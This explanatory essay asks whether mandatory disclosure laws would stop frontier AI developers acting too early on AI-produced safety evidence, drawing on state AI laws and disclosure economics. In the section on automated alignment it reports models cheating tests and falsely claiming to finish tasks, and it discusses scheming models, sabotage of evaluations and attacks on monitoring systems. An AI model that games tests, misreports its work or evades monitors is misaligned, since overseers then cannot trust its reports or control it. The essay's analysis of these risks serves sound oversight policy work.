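# Would Mandatory Disclosure Stop AI Developers Relying Too Early on AI Safety Judgments?

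## AI-produced safety evidence and the duty to disclose it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, test each new model before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. They use the results to decide whether to release the model, and they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, the safety tests and the release decision.

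AI systems now do a growing share of that testing. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe developers that increasingly rely on their own models for engineering and research, including model evaluations and safety research. They note that OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a Codex training run, and that Anthropic made a comparable statement about the tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The output of such work is *AI-produced safety evidence*, meaning test results, analyses, gradings or conclusions about a model's safety that an AI system made or substantially shaped.

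One proposed response is *mandated disclosure*, a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another party. Here the developer (the discloser) would have to state how far its safety conclusions rest on AI work, and someone else (the reader) would be expected to use the statement. Such a duty can help in two ways. It has an *effect before the decision* if the developer acts differently because it knows it will have to disclose, for example by having people recheck an AI system's gradings before release. It serves *accountability after the fact* if others use the statements to investigate, blame, punish or sue once something has gone wrong. Accountability after the fact needs little more than an accurate record, but an effect before the decision requires the developer to care in advance about what the record will show. A law can easily secure an accurate record without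 making the developer care about it in advance.

### Where AI judgment enters a release decision

Suppose a company has trained a new model, B, and wants to know whether B would help an unskilled person break into a water utility's control system. The company has an earlier model, A, do most of the testing and assigns three people to oversee the work.

| Stage | What model A does | Human judgment it replaces |
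|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Writes the code for 300 simulated break-ins and picks the scenarios | Which attacks matter, and whether the set covers them |
| Running it | Runs each scenario 20 times; puts 240 failed runs down to software faults and repeats them | Whether a run failed because of the test or because of something B did |
| Grading | Marks each of the 6,000 runs as harmless or as real help to an attacker | What counts as real help |
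| Reading transcripts | Reads the 90 runs marked as real help and dismisses 80, on the ground that a search engine would return the same facts | Why B answered as it did, and whether that matters |
| Drafting | Writes that B gives unskilled attackers no meaningful help | How strong a conclusion the evidence supports |

The three overseers read 100 transcripts chosen at random, find nothing wrong with the gradings, tighten the wording and sign. Only people signed, but they just chose the question, spot-checked one stage and accepted the answer, while A made the judgments in between. If A had wrongly marked 30 of the 6,000 runs as harmless, a random sample of 100 would miss all 30 about 60 per cent of the time.

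*Premature reliance* means acting on an AI system's safety judgment before there is independent evidence that the judgment is accurate. The company could have obtained such evidence by having experts grade several hundred runs without seeing A's grades, or slip runs whose correct grades they already knew into the set A was grading. Agreement from a second copy of A would not be independent evidence, because the copy would tend to make the same mistakes. Each stage also needs its own evidence, because a system that grades as experts do may still be poor at explaining why another model behaved as it did.

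A company can rely on an AI's safety judgment too early even when the judgment is correct. A may have graded all 6,000 runs correctly. If so, the company released a safe model without good reason to think it safe. Companies find this habit hard to notice in themselves because most of the time nothing goes wrong.

### Misleading assessments without sabotage

Much of the worry about AI systems testing other AI systems is about sabotage, in which one system deliberately passes another that is dangerous. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken verdict even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

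The argument depends on the "overall safety assessment", a judgment that combines all the evidence. It is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated, so that the stated probability matches the real one. The assessment can be a formal safety case, a risk report or a single person's verdict.

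Making that estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. One of these tasks is measurement. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so they measure stand-ins, such as its score on an honesty test or signals from its internal workings. Someone then has to judge what a good result on the stand-in implies about how the model would act if it could do serious harm.

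Another such task is combining the evidence from different studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Some illustrative figures (not theirs) show how much this shared assumption can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is one in ten before any study, an honest model always passes a study, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 9,217. If the shared assumption means that a model that passes one study will pass them all, the ten studies provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is 1 in 19. A developer who wrongly treated the studies as independent would be far too confident that the model was not scheming, although no individual paper contained a mistake.

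Human researchers make these errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so the case against automation depends on AI errors being harder to catch. They give several reasons to expect this:

- Developers train AI systems on human approval. The mistakes that survive such training tend to be the ones human reviewers overlook.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model under test.
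- Copies of a model share their weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and their training data, so their errors coincide more than those of separate human teams.
- AI systems can produce far more research than reviewers can read with care, and a larger body of evidence hides more connections between its parts.
- Safety arguments about systems beyond human ability may eventually rest on reasoning that no person can follow.

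A mistaken safety assessment can lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. In most other sciences, mistakes are tolerable because later experiments expose them. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in a luminiferous aether that carried light, but eventually abandoned the idea.

The paper reasons about what to expect and does not compare how many errors reviewers missed in AI work and in human work. Its evidence on current systems is suggestive at best. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks with no honest solution, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. They grant that many such errors are easy to catch at present. They also think people still make the most important judgments in the early stage of automation, including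 whether the evidence as a whole is enough. But they point out that apparently mechanical work, such as automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour, already contains many small decisions about what to look for, how to build the test and how to read the result, the decisions shown in the middle of the table above.

The developer in this account signs in good faith, having read an assessment that looks sound. A disclosure duty meant to prevent premature reliance would therefore have to address honest overconfidence as well as deceit.

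### What current law makes developers disclose

Three American states have passed similar frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear deliberately coordinated.

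All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage.

*California SB 53* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including how it reviews those assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Roughly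 every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public-records law. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's duties are almost the same. S.8828, the amending bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer them and lets that office consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

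The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in American law.

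| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
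| Express duty to state AI's part in a safety conclusion | None | None | None |

The last row matters most. SB 53 as enacted, the New York amendment as introduced and the Illinois bill as engrossed contain no express duty to say how far a safety conclusion rests on AI work. All three do require a statement about who produced the evidence, but it covers only the part that outside evaluators played. The company in the invented case could truthfully report that it had tested 300 scenarios, found no meaningful help to attackers and used no outside evaluator, without mentioning model A.

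Other provisions might reveal A's role indirectly. If the company wrote that its experts had graded the runs, it would be making a false statement. If its published framework promised human review of AI gradings, it would be bound by that promise, though nothing requires it to make one. The quarterly summaries could cover a model that interferes with the testing of its successor, but they go to the state in confidence and concern the risk from internal use, not the quality of the evidence behind a release. An Illinois auditor might discover the arrangement while examining internal controls, but the audit measures compliance with the statute, which has no rule on such arrangements. Under the good-faith exception, a developer that sincerely believed an overconfident AI assessment would be liable only if the belief was unreasonable, and no court has decided how much checking of an AI grader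 is reasonable. New York's office appears to have the clearest route to an express duty to disclose, since it could consider one under its rulemaking power without new legislation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Charnock and colleagues quote its Measure 7.1, which requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This covers AI systems that test other AI systems, but the information goes in the report on the model doing the testing. If model A evaluates model B, the report on A would include the fact that A evaluates other models, while readers of the report on B would not learn which of B's results came from A or whether anyone had checked them. Charnock and colleagues add that neither the Code nor SB 53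 specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public.

### A proposal for internally used models

Charnock and colleagues, based at the research programme MATS, try to fill that gap. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as model evaluations, safety research and generating training data, whether or not the public can also use it. Model A would therefore qualify even if the company had been selling it for a year.

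The proposed disclosures have four parts. The capabilities part covers how internal models differ from public ones and how the internal models score on tests of AI research skill. The usage part covers the kinds of task the models perform, how long they typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The safety mitigations part covers monitoring and how hard the developer has tried to defeat it. The governance part covers prohibited uses, access and the response to worrying behaviour. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a high-level version, and regulators or trusted third parties would get the sensitive detail.

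For developers unwilling to disclose everything, the proposal sets four priorities: which behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond to them, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, what mitigations are in place, and what share of training-pipeline changes humans review. None of these would reveal how much of the safety evidence for a given release came from an AI system. The fuller list comes closer because it gives AI evaluations as an example of a task to report, but a developer could answer that it uses models for evaluations without linking them to any particular conclusion. The proposal covers the risks of internal use in general. To address premature reliance, it would also need to have developers report what an AI system did and what people checked for each main safety conclusion.

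Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to improve safety practice as well as outside oversight. Their most concrete example is David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows what outsiders can achieve with access, but it is only weak evidence that a published statement would help without it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking closely at their own practices, since they might have to report what they find, and that outsiders often cannot verify a report, so a developer could understate its risks. They nevertheless consider the incentive to mislead weak, partly because reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That accountability comes after the fact,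 so it protects the release decision only if the developer considers it when deciding.

### Five steps from a statement to a changed decision

A disclosure can check a decision only if five things go right in sequence. If each had an 80% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones had, all five would go right about a third of the time.

1. **The statement is true and specific.** "We use AI tools in our evaluations" is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any report and tells the reader nothing about this case. "Model A graded all 6,000 runs and people read 100" is specific, but an outsider without access cannot confirm it.

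2. **Someone competent reads it.** The reader has to see why a sample of 100 is thin. A long technical report can defeat even a willing reader through information overload, the failure to use information because there is too much of it or it is too hard.

3. **That reader can impose a cost.** A regulator might fine the developer, a customer might leave, an insurer might raise its price. The state laws punish missing or false documents and breaches of the developer's own framework. They do not in themselves punish weak evidence that the developer has described truthfully, and an accurate warning may even give it legal cover, meaning protection from blame or liability that comes from having disclosed the risk.

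4. **The developer expects this.** An effect before the decision depends on anticipation. A company that expects no reaction has no reason to recheck A's gradings, and it may feel that publishing has discharged its duty and left it freer to take the risk, an effect that psychologists call moral licensing.

5. **All of it happens before the developer is committed.** The state laws allow a developer to publish its transparency report on the day of release, when it has already fixed the date and promised customers access. They also define deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a developer can put a model to work inside the company for months before it owes the public any report on it. A reader who objects after release can still make the developer pay for the decision, but the developer has already taken it.

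## Theory: when disclosure should change a decision and when it should not

A company with good evidence that its model is safe gains by publishing that evidence, and readers may suspect that a company that publishes nothing has no such evidence. Economists developed this argument for ordinary products around 1980. If it held for AI-produced safety evidence, developers would describe their checks without any law requiring it. The cases where it fails for AI show what a legal duty could add.

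### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a single seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, they know the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers will then pay for 100. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers therefore take silence to mean no apples, and "at least six" to mean exactly six. Economists call this unraveling. Grossman credits Paul Milgrom with a game-theoretic version of the argument, which Milgrom published the same year.

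Grossman found that a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying in this market, even though the seller has no competitors and will never see the buyer again. If the same reasoning applied to safety evidence, the company that had model A grade 6,000 runs would volunteer that people read 100 of the transcripts, because saying nothing would suggest that they had read none.

Several of Grossman's conditions fail here. The apple seller has counted the apples, but the developer knows only what A did and how many transcripts people read, not how often A's gradings are wrong. Relying on A is premature because the developer lacks independent evidence of that error rate. If a developer doesn't report the rate, readers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad figure or never measured one.

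AI safety judgments are also harder to check. Grossman's result covers claims that anyone can verify afterwards at almost no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts this with a doctor who has done good research on ulcers. To explain it properly, the doctor might have to give the patient four years of medical school. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could check that. Similarly, a developer can hand over 6,000 transcripts or write that its automated evaluations are robust.

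The apple buyer also pays less for a doubtful box because he bears the loss if it is half empty. If model B helped someone attack a water utility, most of the victims would have bought nothing from the developer. So a business customer might assume the worst about the gradings and still pay full price for a capable model. A customer who assumes that people did the grading won't notice that the developer has said nothing about it.

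Unraveling can be incomplete even in a simple market. In an essay for The Regulatory Review's series *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), the economist Ginger Zhe Jin reports that Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Only 57.6 per cent of inspections led to a grade posted online, and 48 per cent of the restaurants that withheld their grades had earned an A. On Grossman's reasoning, every A restaurant should have posted its grade. Some owners may have seen little point in doing so because the detailed inspection reports were already online, but diners evidently did not penalise non-disclosure enough to make them post.

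For qualities that buyers cannot check, Grossman offers a second solution, the warranty. If a car is worth $10,000 to its buyer when it runs and $4,000 when it breaks down, a full warranty pays $6,000 on a breakdown. The buyer ends up equally well off either way and doesn't need to judge the car's reliability. A seller who offers less gives the buyer reason to be suspicious. The AI equivalent would be a developer's promise to pay for any catastrophe its model contributed to. Such a promise is worth no more than the developer is able to pay, and someone would first have to show that the model was involved.

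Unlike the market, a legal duty could therefore make every developer answer the same narrow questions, such as whether and how anyone measured the AI grader's error rate. A developer that truthfully answers "We did not measure it" leaves readers little room for a charitable interpretation.

### Why a mandate may still fail

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that disclosure mandates usually fail. They surveyed research on mandates covering loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and many other subjects. They concluded that a mandate works only if lawmakers, disclosers and readers each do several difficult things well, and that all three have reasons not to.

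Lawmakers like disclosure duties because they can respond to a scandal at almost no cost to the treasury, and because companies prefer these duties to stricter rules. When a duty fails, its supporters can always say that it needed more detail, so lawmakers add items and rarely remove any. They also have no good way to decide how much disclosure is enough. If the duty is vague, companies have to guess what it covers, and those that fear punishment disclose everything, but lawmakers can write a precise duty only if they know in advance which facts will matter. A law on AI-produced safety evidence would face this problem as soon as it had to define "AI assistance", which could cover anything from correcting the spelling in a system card to grading every test in it.

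A willing discloser has to work out what the duty means, gather the facts and put them into words, which readers may interpret differently. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, doctors took "likely" to mean anything from 25 to 75 per cent, and a system card that calls serious misuse "unlikely" leaves similar room for interpretation. Unwilling disclosers can omit unfavourable facts or present them favourably. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the incentives might worsen doctors' behaviour, and more often they described the incentives as rewards for better care. Others obey only the letter of the rule. One hospital unit used a single consent statement for all its procedures and handed it to patients just before the procedure began.

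Someone then has to read the disclosure. Many readers would prefer not to make the decision at all. In one study, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information but only 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions. Readers also have to divide their attention among many documents, however well designed each one is. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) gives the example of a mortgage form redesigned by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The form did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers get it along with some 50 others on the day they sign. Ben-Shahar calls this the accumulation problem. No single agency can solve it, because each controls only its own form.

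Ben-Shahar and Schneider think a disclosure that nobody reads can do harm by giving the discloser legal cover. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, but they often do so only if the company hid the term or sprang it on the customer. A company that handed over the correct form can answer that it hid nothing, even if the form was unreadable. The customer then loses a protection they would have had without the disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also suggest that a company may feel freer to take advantage of customers once it has disclosed, an effect called moral licensing.

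Disclosure could similarly give an AI developer some legal protection. Suppose the company reports that people read only 100 of A's transcripts. The report is true, so it does not break California's rule against misleading statements. A business customer that later sued would have to explain why it bought the model after the company had told it how little was checked. The protection would be weaker against an injured stranger who had agreed to nothing, though the company could still cite the disclosure as evidence of good faith. No court has yet decided how much that would help the company.

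Lauren Willis, a law professor, accepts much of this account. In her essay for The Regulatory Review, she calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" but blames the laws that let a company escape responsibility by disclosing. If she is right, disclosure need not give companies legal cover. A legislature that required developers to report their use of AI graders could provide in the same statute that the report is no defence to a claim for harm, though this would not make anyone read the report.

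### What expert readers change

Most of the evidence against mandatory disclosure comes from borrowers, patients and shoppers, but the likely readers of a statement about AI graders are regulators, rival laboratories, outside evaluators and specialist journalists.

*Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reply to their critics in The Regulatory Review, limits their critique to duties on one party to a transaction to inform the other. It excludes factories' emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency and banks' reports to the Federal Reserve, because the government collects that information to enforce its own rules. The quarterly summaries that California requires and the audits in Illinois look like this kind of reporting. But the reason for the exclusion mostly does not apply to them, because the state laws set no standard for checking an AI grader. An official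 who learned how few transcripts people had read would have nothing to enforce unless the company's own framework promised more.

Expert readers avoid many of the mortgage borrower's difficulties because they read system cards regularly, want the information, and can see why a sample of 100 is too small. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves say that people become expert at decisions they make often.

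Some economists have argued that a few expert customers can protect everyone else, because a seller who cannot tell careful customers from careless ones must offer good terms to all of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are less convinced, because companies often can tell them apart. Comcast, the cable company, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they notified it within 30 days, an offer that only readers of the small print would find. This objection is much weaker when the danger is a catastrophe. A developer can offer a demanding customer a private audit or a better contract, but it cannot protect that customer alone from an attack on the water supply. If an expert's objection delays a dangerous release, people who have never heard of system cards also benefit.

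They also doubt that experts need mandates. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their opening essay in The Regulatory Review's series, describes information intermediaries as substitutes for disclosure laws, and their earlier article notes that consumer watchdogs often learn about products by testing them. Outside evaluators can test a model once they have access to it, but they depend on the developer to learn who graded its own runs and how many of the gradings people checked, because they can't discover either by testing model B.

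Some problems with disclosure are as hard for experts as for anyone else. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to produce a large volume of research, which would overload a regulator just as a stack of forms overloads a borrower. Experts also disagree about what matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that the boards that decide what medical researchers must tell their subjects reach very different answers about the same study.

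Lack of motive to respond may be the larger problem. A rival laboratory probably understands the weakness of an AI-graded test better than anyone, but it may well use AI graders itself, so criticizing the test would invite the same criticism. A journalist can embarrass a company within a day, but "staff read 100 transcripts" is not very newsworthy until something has gone wrong. A regulator may have a small staff and, for the reason just given, no rule to apply. These are guesses about incentives, but they suggest that a developer might reasonably expect silence even from people who fully understood its statement.

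Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of people's existing routines. Readers must be able to use it in ordinary decisions, and disclosers must notice how readers respond and routinely take that into account in running their business. The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows fit this account, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider them useful. Diners see the grade at the door, when they are choosing where to eat, and an owner who loses customers knows what to fix.

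A model release has no obvious equivalent of the restaurant door, where diners see a hygiene grade before they decide to eat. A corporate customer decides whether to buy after the release, an insurer reconsiders its terms at renewal, and an Illinois auditor reports once a year. A transparency report published on release day reaches none of them before the developer has decided to release the model. By Fung, Graham and Weil's reasoning, the same facts would do more good if they went to someone whose approval the developer already needs before a release, such as its board of directors.

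### Scrutiny beforehand or a record for later

Disclosure can improve a developer's decisions even if few people read it, as long as the developer worries that somebody might. Jin argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overlook this because they assume that disclosure works only through readers. After Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, posted ratings of dialysis clinics, death rates fell at the poorly rated clinics, although overall patient numbers did not change. Large water utilities cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent when they had to report contaminants, although their customers could hardly switch to another supplier. Some large companies promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90 per cent before they had published their first reports under a 1986 disclosure law.

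Jin adds that a company under a duty to report can no longer plead ignorance. When Congress required ratings of how easily sport utility vehicles roll over, manufacturers had to start measuring the risk. The legal scholar Eric Orts, also writing in The Regulatory Review, argues that a firm that has to produce information about its own performance may review that performance in the process. In the company that used model A, this could happen while the report is being drafted. An employee might write that staff read 100 of 6,000 transcripts, realize that this looks like too few, and ask for another 500 to be read before the report is released.

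This is the strongest argument that disclosure can affect a decision before it is made, and it does not depend on consumers paying attention. However, its examples involve things people can count and compare, such as deaths, violations and tonnes of pollutant. A clinic with a poor rating knows that it has done worse than others and can tell next year whether it has improved. A developer's statement about AI graders has no such scale. A duty to disclose a number, such as the grader's error rate on runs where experts had already agreed on the correct grade, would be closer to Jin's examples than a duty to disclose a description.

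The opposing position is that disclosure does little to change the release decision but becomes valuable later. In the week before release, the company has announced a date, its competitors are close behind, and it sincerely believes its safety assessment. A possible complaint from an unknown reader matters little by comparison. But if the model contributes to a disaster, investigators can use the statement to see what the company claimed, which parts of the evidence came from an AI system and what people had checked, without reconstructing it from memories and deleted files. They can do this even if nobody read the statement when it was published, so most of the objections about overload and inattention do not apply. Orts describes securities law in similar terms, arguing that when a company lies or hides something material, its disclosures give investors and the government grounds to act.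 A careful developer also benefits because it can prove that it was careful.

On this second view, a law should focus on making disclosures accurate and detailed and on preserving the underlying files, and nobody should expect it to stop many releases. On the first view, timing and readership matter most. The two views partly overlap, because a company that expects someone to use the record against it has a reason to behave better now.

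### What the prospect of punishment can do

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways of making firms take care: liability for the harm they cause, and rules they must follow in advance. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will weigh that harm against the cost of preventing it, as society would want. Liability has an advantage when the firm understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the regulator doesn't have to work out the right rule. AI developers generally know more about their models than officials do.

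Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. A company with $1 billion to lose treats a $10 billion disaster as a $1 billion one. Liability also works badly when the firm may escape a claim because the harm appears years later, has several possible causes or is spread over many people. Someone who attacked a water utility might have used three different models and a search engine, and it could be impossible to tell which had mattered. These gaps are more serious when the harm is irreversible, because compensation cannot undo it.

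Disclosure can fix only part of this problem. A record of what model A did and what people checked makes it easier to trace a disaster to a careless decision, so the developer has more reason to fear being caught. But disclosure does not increase the amount the developer can pay. The fines in the state laws are too small to make up for this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and damage to reputation.

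### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers, perhaps in millions of dollars, shows how these forces combine. A developer can act now on an AI system's judgment that its model is safe, or wait for independent evidence. Acting now gains it 50. There is a 5 per cent chance that the judgment is wrong in a way that causes serious harm, in which case the developer can lose at most 600. Its expected loss is 5 per cent of 600, or 30. This is less than the gain of 50, so the developer relies on the AI.

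Now suppose the developer must disclose what it has done, and the disclosure draws an objection with probability *q*. An objection costs the developer 100, perhaps because a large customer leaves or a regulator opens an inquiry. The expected cost of relying now is 30 + 100*q*. The developer waits if this exceeds 50, which happens when *q* is above 0.2.

If disclosing the weakness gives the developer legal cover that limits its loss to 400, its expected loss falls to 20 and the cost of relying becomes 20 + 100*q*. The developer now waits only when *q* is above 0.3.

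| Situation | Expected loss from harm | Expected cost of objections | Total cost of relying | Choice, for a gain of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 30 | 0 | 30 | Relies |
| Disclosure, *q* = 0.05 | 30 | 5 | 35 | Relies |
| Disclosure, *q* = 0.25 | 30 | 25 | 55 | Waits |
| Disclosure with legal cover, *q* = 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 25 | Relies |
| Disclosure with legal cover, *q* = 0.25 | 20 | 25 | 45 | Relies |
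| Disclosure with legal cover, *q* = 0.35 | 20 | 35 | 55 | Waits |

The fourth row shows the worrying case, where objections are rare and disclosure brings cover. The developer's loss from relying is then 25, compared with 30 without a disclosure law. This developer would have relied anyway, but one that stood to gain only 28 would rely only under the law, because 28 is more than 25 but less than 30. In this example, disclosure with cover reduces the loss from relying whenever *q* is below 0.1.

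If the harm to society would be 10,000, the developer ought to wait in every row of the table, because the expected harm is 5 per cent of that, or 500. The developer ignores most of this harm because it cannot lose more than 600. It would choose to wait if it could lose more than 1,000. Even a developer rich enough to pay the full 10,000 would go ahead if it thought the chance of anyone tracing the harm to it was below 10 per cent, since its expected loss would then be below 50. A record that raised the chance of tracing from 5 to 20 per cent would change that developer's decision, even if no reader objected on the day of release. The same record would have much less effect on a developer that could lose only 600.

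Besides waiting, the developer can be more careful by paying for extra checks. Suppose *q* is 0.15, so that disclosure alone does not stop the release. The developer could pay 9 to have experts regrade several hundred runs, which would cut the chance of a harmful mistake from 5 to 4 per cent and save it 6 in expected losses. Without disclosure, the check would not be worth buying. If publishing the check also lowered *q* to 0.05, the developer would save another 10, for a net gain of 7. But a cursory review that cost 1 and caught nothing would gain it 9 if it reassured readers just as well, so disclosure rewards good checking only if readers can recognise it.

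The developer has to estimate the 5 per cent figure, and it may be overconfident. If it believes the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent, it puts its expected loss at only 6, and without legal cover it will not wait unless *q* is above 0.44. The prospect of punishment has little effect on a developer that does not expect to be wrong. An objection can influence even a developer that has no doubts, because the developer loses 100 whether or not the AI's judgment was correct. But the objection has to be more than twice as likely as under the 5 per cent estimate, and the developer has to expect it before committing to the release.

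## Experiments on people who must disclose

The worked example assumes that a developer only weighs gains and losses. People also react to disclosing itself, and researchers have measured that reaction in advisers and auditors. In some experiments, people behaved worse when they had to disclose information than when it stayed secret. In others, they behaved better, mainly when they could still get rid of what they would have to disclose.

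### Advisers who cannot refuse the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. Each of the 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guess was to the true value.

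In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In a second, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know this. In a third, advisers had the same incentive as in the second, but the estimator saw it disclosed in a line of large bold type under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested $16.48 when everyone gained from accuracy, $20.16 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $24.16 when they had a disclosed one. They also wrote down their own best guess and earned money if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they said. Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by $3.32, and those with a disclosed conflict by more than $7.

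Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the warning to make the client discount the advice and raises the number to compensate. The second is moral licensing. Guilt limits how far most advisers will mislead a client, but exaggerating feels fairer once the client has been warned.

An AI developer has reason to exaggerate strategically only if it expects readers to discount AI-graded results. It might then add more AI-graded tests or word its conclusion more strongly. Moral licensing does not depend on how readers react, so even an unread disclosure could produce it. Both explanations predict the higher suggestions in the coin-jar experiment, so that result does not distinguish between them. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both in follow-up studies as ways disclosure can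 make advice more biased.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the finding with a different task and 97 pairs of adults from Pittsburgh. The adviser knew how many dots on a 900-dot grid were filled, while the client could see only nine. Clients earned $5 for guessing within 10 of the right number. Advisers earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Advisers who had to disclose these payments overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not have to. Loewenstein worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

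Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* used the coin-jar task again, but gave advisers a reputation with clients to protect. This reduced bias only when advisers did not have to disclose the conflict. If the same happens outside the laboratory, requiring disclosure could weaken the restraint that reputation already provides.

Other researchers have found that the harmful effect of disclosure shrinks when clients get feedback or can punish bad advisers, or when social norms discourage bias. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments most favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection applies to AI safety testing, where the main worry is a developer that sincerely believes an overconfident assessment.

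### Advisers who can refuse it

The coin-jar advisers could not give up their conflict of interest, but many professionals can. A doctor, for example, can turn down a drug company's gifts. In two further experiments, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between earning $5 if the client guessed the number of dots accurately, which removed the conflict, and $10 if the client's guess was at least 100 too high.

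| Sah and Loewenstein's experiment | Advisers | Could they refuse the conflict? | Share accepting it: no disclosure / mandatory disclosure | Average overstatement in dots: no disclosure / mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | No | All / all | 29 / 92 |
| 2 | 101 | Yes | 63% / 33% | 62 / 8 |
| 3 | 248 | Yes | 39% / 16% | 57 / 23 |

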